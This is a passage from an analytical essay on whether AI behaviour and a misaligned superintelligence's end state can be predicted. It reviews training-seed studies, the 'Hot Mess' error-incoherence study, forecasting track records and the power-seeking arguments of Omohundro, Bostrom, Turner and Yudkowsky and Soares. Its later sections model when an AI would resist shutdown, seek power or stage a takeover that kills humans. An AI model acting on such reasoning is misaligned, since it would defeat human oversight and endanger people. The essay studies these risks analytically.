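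Safety-relevant behaviour also varies between training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models and found that the particular pretraining run affects which harmful requests a model fails to refuse much more than the data does, although the data has more influence on how often it fails overall. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a measure related to the faithfulness of a model's reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same reward. The results differed more between these runs than between the two kinds of reward the experiment was meant to compare.

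Standard tests can miss a difference that later training brings out. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes two versions of a model that shared their first 49 billion tokens of training. For the last 500 million, about 1% of the total, one got ordinary web text and the other got safety data. Even versions that matched on the standard tests after initial fine-tuning lost different amounts of their tendency to refuse when given identical further training. Post-training differences also matter. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), models with the same pretraining but different post-training gave in to user pressure on different questions.

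Increasing model size may reduce some of this variation. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next token. The models become more alike early in training, then diverge sharply, then slowly reconverge. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smallest never do. Models also agree more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if training most firmly fixes whatever contributes most to the loss.

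### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A single finished model can also behave differently each time someone runs it. This matters for end-state claims because they assume an optimiser that keeps heading for the same target. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail more like an agent with the wrong goal or more like one with no stable goal. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

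error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. The team calls variance divided by error the *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes have nothing in common.

The team's main results use a logarithmic version of the formula, but the squared version behaves similarly and is easier to calculate by hand. We can write each answer to a multiple-choice question as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and assume that the model always picks the same wrong option when it errs.

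| Right answers in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the last row is the most reliable of the three and also the most "incoherent". The measure over a set of questions depends on how the errors are spread. A model that always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right and always makes the same mistake on each of the other 10 is also right 90% of the time, but has an error-incoherence of 0.

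Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. For each software repair, they recorded which automatic tests it passed. Some safety questions were open-ended and had no fixed right answer, so they measured only how much the answers to those questions varied.

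Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question, and found that the longer attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent. On one question about being disconnected, chosen because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

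Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The team interprets this to mean that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

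Allowing the models more reasoning usually made their errors slightly more consistent. Averaging several answers had a much larger effect, since the variance of an average of E independent answers is 1/E of the variance of one. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email can't average that action with others it might have taken. Uncorrected errors accumulate along the path, as in the feedback system with k = 0.

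Hägele and colleagues conclude in a summary of their work that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of goals nobody trained for. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that their measure doesn't capture how often a model fails. A system whose errors were tiny but almost entirely due to variance would count as highly incoherent and could still be extremely dangerous. He also reads the results on model size as leaning against their conclusion, since errors stayed as consistent or became more consistent as models grew in most of the experiments.

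Two members of the team replied under his post, agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence, and revised the summary. One of them defended the main result about longer tasks and argued that if a model pursues an unintended goal, it is better for that goal to vary between runs.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about length itself. A long chain of reasoning can make more answers to a question seem plausible than a short chain can, so the pattern might come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

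The table supports RobertM's first objection. A strong chess player's rare mistakes may also have nothing in common, and the player still wins. To predict where a system will end up, we need to know how large its errors are compared with the width of the outcome class, whichever part of the formula they come from. The study gives a reason not to treat every failure of today's models as a sign of a hidden target, but its method works only when the right answer is known, so it can't rule out hidden targets. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate if developers train a very capable system on the wrong objective.

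### How much the loss leaves open

Behaviour that the training loss leaves open may still be predictable from something else, so predictions need not be limited to what training measures. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that begin to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on narrow data. They varied the training schedule in search of runs that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They could also use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would bring out bad answers.

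Preferences can be stable across seeds when developers train for them directly. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated several kinds of post-training for political party preference with three seeds. The typical spread in the agreement score was between 0.012 and 0.076. This fits the rule, since the preference was part of what the training targeted.

The largest gap in the evidence is on large models. Nearly all the models that researchers have pretrained repeatedly have at most 3 billion weights, because each run is expensive. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare there too. If models keep becoming more alike as they get larger, the variation seen in small ones may overstate how much to expect in the most advanced systems.

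A developer could test this by pretraining several large models that differ only in their seeds, post-training them identically, and comparing their behaviour in situations that neither stage rewarded. If the models agreed almost as closely as two post-trained copies of a single pretraining run, the rule would be wrong for large models, and one model's behaviour would be good evidence about the next. Running the same comparison at three or four smaller sizes would cost far less and show whether disagreement shrinks as models grow. The other half of the rule would fail if scaling laws began to predict the final loss badly, or if seeds began to change it substantially.

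Until someone runs such a test, a forecaster can be fairly confident that a larger model will reach a lower loss, but should spread probability over the different goals and habits compatible with that loss.

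## Check the record of long-range forecasts

People have long forecast where politics and technology would stand decades later, and enough time has passed to check some of those forecasts. This record is useful because we can't rerun world history with different chance events to see where it ends up. When someone predicts an end state but admits to not knowing the steps, it helps to know how often such forecasts have been right before we trust them.

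### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals in world politics how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 he also asked how likely various national borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Forecasters had to estimate how likely an outcome was by a certain date, but not how it would come about. For example, they could be right about Pakistan without foreseeing that its tests would follow India's in 1998.

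One way to score such forecasts is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened had a higher forecast than one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% and 40% to two countries that later test a bomb, and 50%, 10% and 0% to three that don't. Matching each country that tested with each one that didn't makes six pairs. The country that tested has the higher forecast in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

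Tetlock and colleagues report the following values in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to three commentators. The specialists had worked on the topic professionally, and the generalists were the other participants.

| Forecasts | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

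The specialists' forecasts about proliferation were almost as accurate at 25 years as at 5. Their forecasts about borders were no more accurate than the generalists', and both groups were much less accurate over longer periods.

The AUC depends only on the ranking, so halving every forecast would leave it unchanged. The Brier score also measures how accurate the probabilities are. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Across all three horizons, specialists averaged 0.034 on proliferation and generalists 0.057, whereas forecasting the overall frequency for every country would have scored about 0.08. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, too close to tell apart, and forecasting the overall frequency would have scored 0.128.

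Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, thinks expertise helps most when a process follows a pattern that isn't obvious to everyone. A country needs a short list of things to build a nuclear bomb, while borders change for many local reasons. Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suspects that generalists assumed any threatened state would want nuclear weapons and underrated domestic politics and sanctions. The averages partly support her. Generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of getting nuclear weapons over 25 years, compared with 6% from specialists, but specialists gave Iran a slightly higher chance than generalists did (52% against 46%).

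The difference between the two topics also fits what we know about optimisers. A government that wants a bomb has a clear target, and specialists can judge whether it has the means. Borders often result from a struggle between several governments and movements, and may end up where none of them intended. But Tetlock did not design the study to test this, and other differences between the topics could explain the gap.

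The high scores are limited evidence of skill. Tetlock's team admits to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history", and deliberately chose things that change slowly. Easy cases raise the AUC without any gain in skill. If the forecaster in the example also gives 0% to ten countries like Iceland, and none of them tests a bomb, the AUC rises from 0.83 to 25/26 = 0.96. The researchers left out Iceland for this reason, but they kept Sweden and Brazil, which had given up their weapons programmes. The samples were also small, with four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and Pakistan was responding to India, so the specialists' success depends on two or three independent events.

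Even the specialists did slightly worse at 25 years than at 5, so these results include no case where the end was easier to predict than the middle. Treisman gives an example from his own research, in which the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict in the long run than in the short run. The third commentator, Paul Poast, points out in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that we can predict tomorrow's routine and the eventual merging of the continents, but the years and decades in between are hard to predict. Most claims about AI concern those decades.

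Poast also defends the political scientist John Mearsheimer's 1990 forecast that Europe would return to large-scale war. Mearsheimer had assumed that NATO would dissolve, and Poast considers the forecast quite accurate because NATO expanded instead. That seems too generous, because a conditional forecast is untested if its condition is never met. The same applies to claims about what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence.

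### Why older forecasts are hard to score

For Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed older forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" by 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to mark as wrong, since the actual figure was about 370.

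Most of these forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Getting half of their predictions right would be a good result if they had claimed to be 50% sure, but a bad one if they had claimed to be 90% sure. Muehlhauser could rarely compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, so he couldn't tell whether the forecasters were skilful or had picked easy questions. Few of them had much reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check the forecasts.

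People who argue about forecasting usually rely on hand-picked examples. Muehlhauser observes that those who believe in long-range forecasting list old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list famous failures. *Failures in technology forecasting* examines some of the failures that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord cite. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said 10%. A few years later he was running the first reactor. Things with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so this may not have been a bad forecast. One reader replied that an expert who says "remote" and means 10% misleads the public just as much as one who is wrong. That is a fair complaint, but it is about how experts communicate, not how often they are wrong. Someone could probably find four famous failures whether experts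 were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time.

AI predictions provide a less selective sample. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database covering 1950 to 2012. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. An expert's prediction from that period that human-level AI was twenty years away is therefore very weak evidence of when it will arrive.

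The same paper includes a warning against letting forecasters grade their own predictions. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers judged 42% of them true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues found impressive given how specific the predictions were. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another.

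Armstrong and colleagues also suggest a check that works before a forecast comes due. We replay history in our imagination with slight changes and ask whether the forecast would still have held. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it while technological civilisation continued. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which uses the dates of the agricultural and industrial revolutions to predict the next one, does badly, because a different climate or less coal in Europe could have moved those dates by centuries. The check is only as reliable as our sense of what could have happened, and replays with bacteria have overturned some very plausible stories.

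### AI forecasts that have come due

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and related events. The institute has since scored the first 38 of the 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

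Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows are standard tests of AI systems in competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
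| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progressed faster than expected in general, which affected all four questions, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the probabilities would imply that the experts gave the combined result about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but that calculation is valid only if the questions are independent.

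The participants were too optimistic about green technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals generally did no better than they would have by assuming either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

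The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views about long-term risk to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' near-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. There are two possible explanations, and we can't tell from these data which is right. One is that the participants didn't differ much in skill. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so a correlation would be hard to detect. The other is that forecasting a test score two years ahead requires different knowledge from forecasting long-term risks to humanity.

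Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated AI. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected AI systems to reach 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best score was 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' revenue, however, predicting only about half of what those companies earned. *2025 in AI predictions* lists bolder predictions that failed, such as a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that a forecast of test scores differs from a forecast of human-level AI. Someone may expect fast progress on the tests but still expect human-level AI to come late, because they think the tests measure little of what matters.

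Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. In this detailed scenario, AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimate that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace and judge most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

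The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, partly because 7 of them concern computing power. Results varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 104% of the pace in the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. Kurzweil's scores are a reason to be careful with self-assessment, but Lifland and Kokotajlo published every quantitative prediction with its result, and they found that they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

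At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 32 months from its publication to the end of 2027 would become 32/0.65 = 49 months, ending in about May 2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the final rise to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their dates have moved in both directions since the scenario appeared. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

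These grades don't cover the end of the scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is useful to work out specific hypotheses even if each is unlikely. Fifteen independent predictions that are each 80% likely have only a 3.5% chance of all coming true, so we should expect errors along the way. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI kills humanity and one in which people keep control of it. Both follow the same course until 2027, so good grades for 2025 don't show which is more likely. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* said that researchers can grade predictions about test scores and revenue, but not yet claims about whether the AI has the intended goals.

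### Errors about dates and errors about direction

A forecast can get the timing of an event wrong, or predict an event that never happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes both kinds of error in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 (Kokotajlo, 2021) | It did so in late 2022 | Date |
| AI beats humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 (Kokotajlo, 2021) | It did so in late 2022 | Date |
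| AI-generated propaganda rises (Kokotajlo, 2021) | No such rise by early 2025 | Direction |
| One summer's work brings a significant advance towards machines that use language or form concepts (Dartmouth proposal, 1955) | It took decades | Date |
| Digital computers may be near their limit (Dreyfus, 1965) | They went far beyond it | Direction |

The last two rows show how much the verdict on a forecast can depend on when someone judges it. The Dartmouth proposal came from four leading computing researchers, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was an outsider who ridiculed the field. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Dreyfus had been far more accurate, because he foresaw that the early successes would stall and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. Since then, digital computers have learned to write fluent prose and solve olympiad problems. The Dartmouth group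 now looks badly wrong about the schedule but largely right about what digital computers would eventually be able to do, while Dreyfus looks largely right about the schedule but badly wrong about those eventual abilities.

Errors about dates can be large even when most of a model is sound. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become affordable. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on the grading of *AI 2027*, she was close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

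A missed date is weak evidence that a forecast got the direction wrong. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that something will never happen, and that otherwise it is equally likely to happen before or after 2030. If 2030 passes without it, the chance that it will never happen rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45) = 18%. This also makes it easy to keep defending a forecast indefinitely by saying it is merely late. An end-state claim therefore needs both a likely date and a horizon, after which it counts as wrong.

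An error about the date can also make a forecast wrong about the outcome. A ten-year delay doesn't affect the claim that AI will eventually surpass humans. But it might falsify the claim that AI will do so before anyone knows how to control it, because researchers would have ten more years to work on the problem.

### What a good record can't tell us

A forecast of human extinction can only lose points, because nobody would be left to score it if it came true. Tetlock's data on nuclear war show a milder form of this problem. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and other participants gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the specialists would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war.

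A quiet period therefore favours whoever gave the lowest probabilities. If one forecaster always says 1% and another always says 10%, it takes 25 independent questions on which nothing happens to favour the first by 10 to 1, since (0.99/0.90)²⁵ ≈ 10.8. A single event then almost cancels this, because the second forecaster gave it ten times the probability. We can wait for more questions when the events are ordinary, but we can't when the event is extinction, and a rule that always predicts no change will be right every time until then.

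These studies also don't test whether people can predict a strongly optimised system's final state more accurately than its intermediate states, because none of them scores the same forecasters on both. The nuclear forecasts cover several horizons, but none of the governments in them had an advantage close to a chess engine's over a beginner. The 2022 tournament asked about both near-term AI progress and long-term risks, but most of its long-term questions are still unresolved.

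Researchers could start with an inexpensive chess study. They could show people a game after ten moves and ask them to predict the engine's next move, who will be ahead after twenty and thirty moves, and who will win. The games should include opponents as strong as the engine and opponents 200, 400 and 800 rating points weaker. If the argument about optimisers is right, forecasts of the winner should improve as the gap widens, even though the next move stays hard to guess. With a large enough gap, the winner should also be easier to predict than who will be ahead after twenty moves. The researchers would need to use the Brier score for this, because the AUC can't be calculated if the engine wins every game. To tell 95% accuracy from 90%, they would need about 430 forecasts of each kind (at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference).

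A harder version would use AI agents working on long software projects. Forecasters would predict which files an agent will change and which tests the program will pass halfway through and at the end. Half would know the agent's goal, and the other half would know only how capable it is. The second group's position is closer to ours with superintelligence, and comparing them would show how much forecasts of the final result depend on knowing the goal.

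## Judge the claim that misaligned superintelligence ends one way by any route

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict what a superintelligence would do to humanity without knowing its goal. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, and they expect this of any superintelligence built with methods like today's. Their argument in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its companion pages runs roughly as follows:

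1. A superintelligence will reach whatever it steers towards, even if people try to stop it.
2. Training will give it preferences that nobody can predict in detail.
3. Almost all the preferences it might have leave no place for humans.
4. So if anyone builds one, everyone dies, whatever its goals and methods turn out to be.

They don't claim to be completely certain. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its essay *The Problem* reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon intervene aggressively.

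### What the chess comparison leaves out

The rules of chess fix the engine's target, but nobody knows what a superintelligence's would be, so the comparison supports only the claim that it will get what it steers towards. To forecast extinction, we also have to consider each possible target:

P(extinction) = sum over targets of P(target) × P(extinction | target).

Suppose there is a 40% chance that training produces a target best met without humans, and a 60% chance that it produces one that includes them. If people can usually stop a system with a bad target, so that it kills everyone only a tenth of the time, the risk is 4%. If nobody can ever stop it, the risk is 40%. More capability can't raise it further, because the other 60% of the probability is on targets that include people. (The figures are invented, and they assume that capability doesn't affect which target the system has.)

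Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes another comparison from the book, to a lottery ticket. We don't know which numbers will come up, but we can safely predict that the ticket will lose. MIRI likewise describes most of the tickets humanity could draw as losing ones, and rightly warns against treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely just because the details are unknown. But we know a lottery's odds because we know how many combinations there are and that each is equally likely. An AI's goals come from training, which doesn't pick them evenly from a list.

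### From many goals to the same means

The usual reason for expecting most goals to be dangerous is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even an advanced chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, since it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to acquire resources, which could help it win. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this, arguing that some means help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He listed survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

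*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why a system would try to survive: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". MIRI adds that a system would treat an attempt to change its goal as an obstacle, because it would do less for its old goal once it had a new one.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In its simplest case, an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to a single final state, such as being switched off for good. The other leads to a corridor from which the agent can choose any of nine other final states. If we draw a value for each of the ten states at random from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest value, so the best state is behind the second door with probability 9/10.

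The theorem doesn't need the random draws. If we rearrange any ten different values among the states in every possible way, the highest value ends up behind the second door in nine-tenths of the rearrangements. Turner and colleagues use this kind of count when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. A reward function assigns a value to each state, and for each function they count how many of its rearrangements favour each choice. In the game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones that look nothing like the game's score.

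They measure the power that a state gives an agent as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the total reward from then on if the agent acts perfectly. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula averages over the goals the agent might have. If the agent can never leave s, then V(s) = R(s)/(1 − γ), and the formula gives the average reward in s, which is 0.5 if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If it can move to its favourite of nine states and stay there, the formula gives the average of the highest of nine draws, which is 0.9.

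The tendency to keep options open depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If γ is 0, the agent compares only the final state behind the first door with the corridor behind the second, so it is equally likely to choose either. An action that leads to more power also isn't always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes an environment in which one action leads to more power than another (0.75 against 0.67) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it can be a detour. Similarly, you can reach more places from an airport than from a bus stop, but going to the airport would be a detour for most errands.

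Turner and colleagues proved their results for perfect agents in finite, fully observable environments. Later theorems cover some imperfect agents and agents that learn their goals. But the step from staying switched on to taking over is still a conjecture. Turner and colleagues expect far-sighted agents to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", though they write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

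### Where the odds over goals come from

Counting rearrangements of an agent's values shows how common a kind of goal is among all the goals that someone could write down. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of how it would act on rearranged ones. The count matters only if training could easily have produced the rearranged values.

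Designers don't choose rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose training makes an agent value being off above everything else in 95% of cases and leaves its values random in the other 5%. The chance that it prefers the second door falls from 90% to 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. The theorem doesn't address whether developers can reliably train agents this way.

The result also depends on how we divide the world into states. In an example that Thorstad calls Dreamland, designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If the network has 91 states, the harmless door leads to the best state with probability 91/100, and most agents will choose it. If this worked, the danger would be easy to remove. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep states are much the same. But then we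 learn little from counting states, and we need to know which differences the agent cares about.

I think this means the count can't be used to estimate odds, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's informal reasoning. Extra energy and computers, unlike extra sheep, help with goals as different as proving theorems, making paperclips and curing cancer. How much they help, and whether a given system would harm people to get them, still depends on its goals.

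Even if an agent's goals are random, they may not lead it to pursue everything on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, keep its desires, and prefer choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency for the agent to acquire resources or improve itself. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity could reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

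### How much power-seeking follows

Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that most agents would pursue it. The argument for extinction requires a much stronger claim, that most agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

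Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, thinks instrumental convergence is partly right but proves a limit on it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Any notion of power that could be a convergent goal leaves some pairs of options unranked. For example, one choice might bring money and another allies, and which is more useful depends on the agent's goal. In such cases, we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it seeks power. Tarsney argues that the idea is more predictive when an agent can gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that controls everything has both the money and the allies.

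The ten-state example can show how much the chance of success matters. Suppose an agent can already reach k of n final states, and can try to seize control of all n. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and failure is worth 0. The values of the states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If M is the highest value among the n − k new states, the gamble is worthwhile only if all k of the old values are below pM. This has probability (pM)ᵏ, and the average of Mᵏ is (n − k)/n, so

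P(the agent gambles) = pᵏ × (n − k)/n.

| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Agent already has 1 of 10 states | Agent already has 9 of 99 states |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 89% | 83% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 0.2% |

An agent with few options would often gamble even at poor odds, but an agent that already has several good options would gamble only if it were nearly sure of winning. The average gain is also small for the second agent. The best of nine states is worth 0.90 on average and the best of 99 is worth 0.99, so a mild preference against harming people could outweigh the difference of 0.09.

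These results depend on the values having a maximum. If an agent instead valued every extra unit of resources equally and held a millionth of the total, it would risk its share for a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting everything, because the gamble would be worth a thousand times as much on average. Thorstad uses the term *rapid swamping* for goals whose achievable gains outweigh any disvalue the agent places on human disempowerment. The forecast of extinction therefore depends heavily on how often training produces such goals. The other worrying case is a superintelligence strong enough to be certain of success, because even an easily satisfied agent gains a little by taking over if it risks nothing and doesn't care about people.

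### Whether humans would be in the way

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has asked why we should think of the future as a chess game against an AI. A chess game has two sides, and one wins only if the other loses. It's unclear why all humans would be on one side and all AIs on the other, or whether "winning" would mean killing everyone or just ending up richer.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI doesn't need to regard people as opponents. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine a superintelligence that values symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical, but the same atoms could form far more symmetrical objects. Even an AI that oddly preferred symmetrical humans would do better by cloning the most symmetrical one and storing the clones using few resources. They compare this with farmers, who keep chickens in terrible conditions because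 nobody has a cheaper way to make eggs. They conclude that an AI would keep people alive and well only if it cared about them directly, at least a little.

MIRI gives further reasons why an indifferent AI might kill people. The AI could use the matter and energy that they depend on, it might kill them to prevent them from building a rival AI, or the heat and waste from its industry could make the planet uninhabitable.

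Trade is a possible alternative to conflict. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything. MIRI replies that this fails if the stronger party gains more by taking what the weaker one has, and notes that people stopped keeping most working horses once they had cars. For example, suppose trading with humans is worth 30 to an AI, and taking over their land and energy is worth 100 before subtracting losses from the conflict. The AI would trade if those losses were 80 but take over if they were 20. A stronger AI would presumably lose less in a conflict, so trade would protect people least against the strongest AIs.

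An AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth and the AI would give up very little by leaving it to them. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that a man worth $170 billion won't give you $77 merely because it's a tiny share of his wealth. This is a good answer if the AI has no concern for people at all. But because the AI would give up so little, a weak concern could be enough, provided that the concern is for people living as they would choose, and not for the farm of symmetrical clones.

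The objection about two sides has more force. Several AIs might disagree with one another, and some might side with humans. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to dragons that people try to enslave, and say that the grown dragons "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". The paper replies that dragons don't exist, so we can't learn anything from how they would behave. Still, rivalry among AIs isn't enough to protect people, because at least one powerful party would have to want them to survive. Rival AIs might end up at a compromise, like the two opposed correctors, and a compromise between two indifferent AIs could be just as empty of humans as either one's first choice.

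### Whether an AI could win

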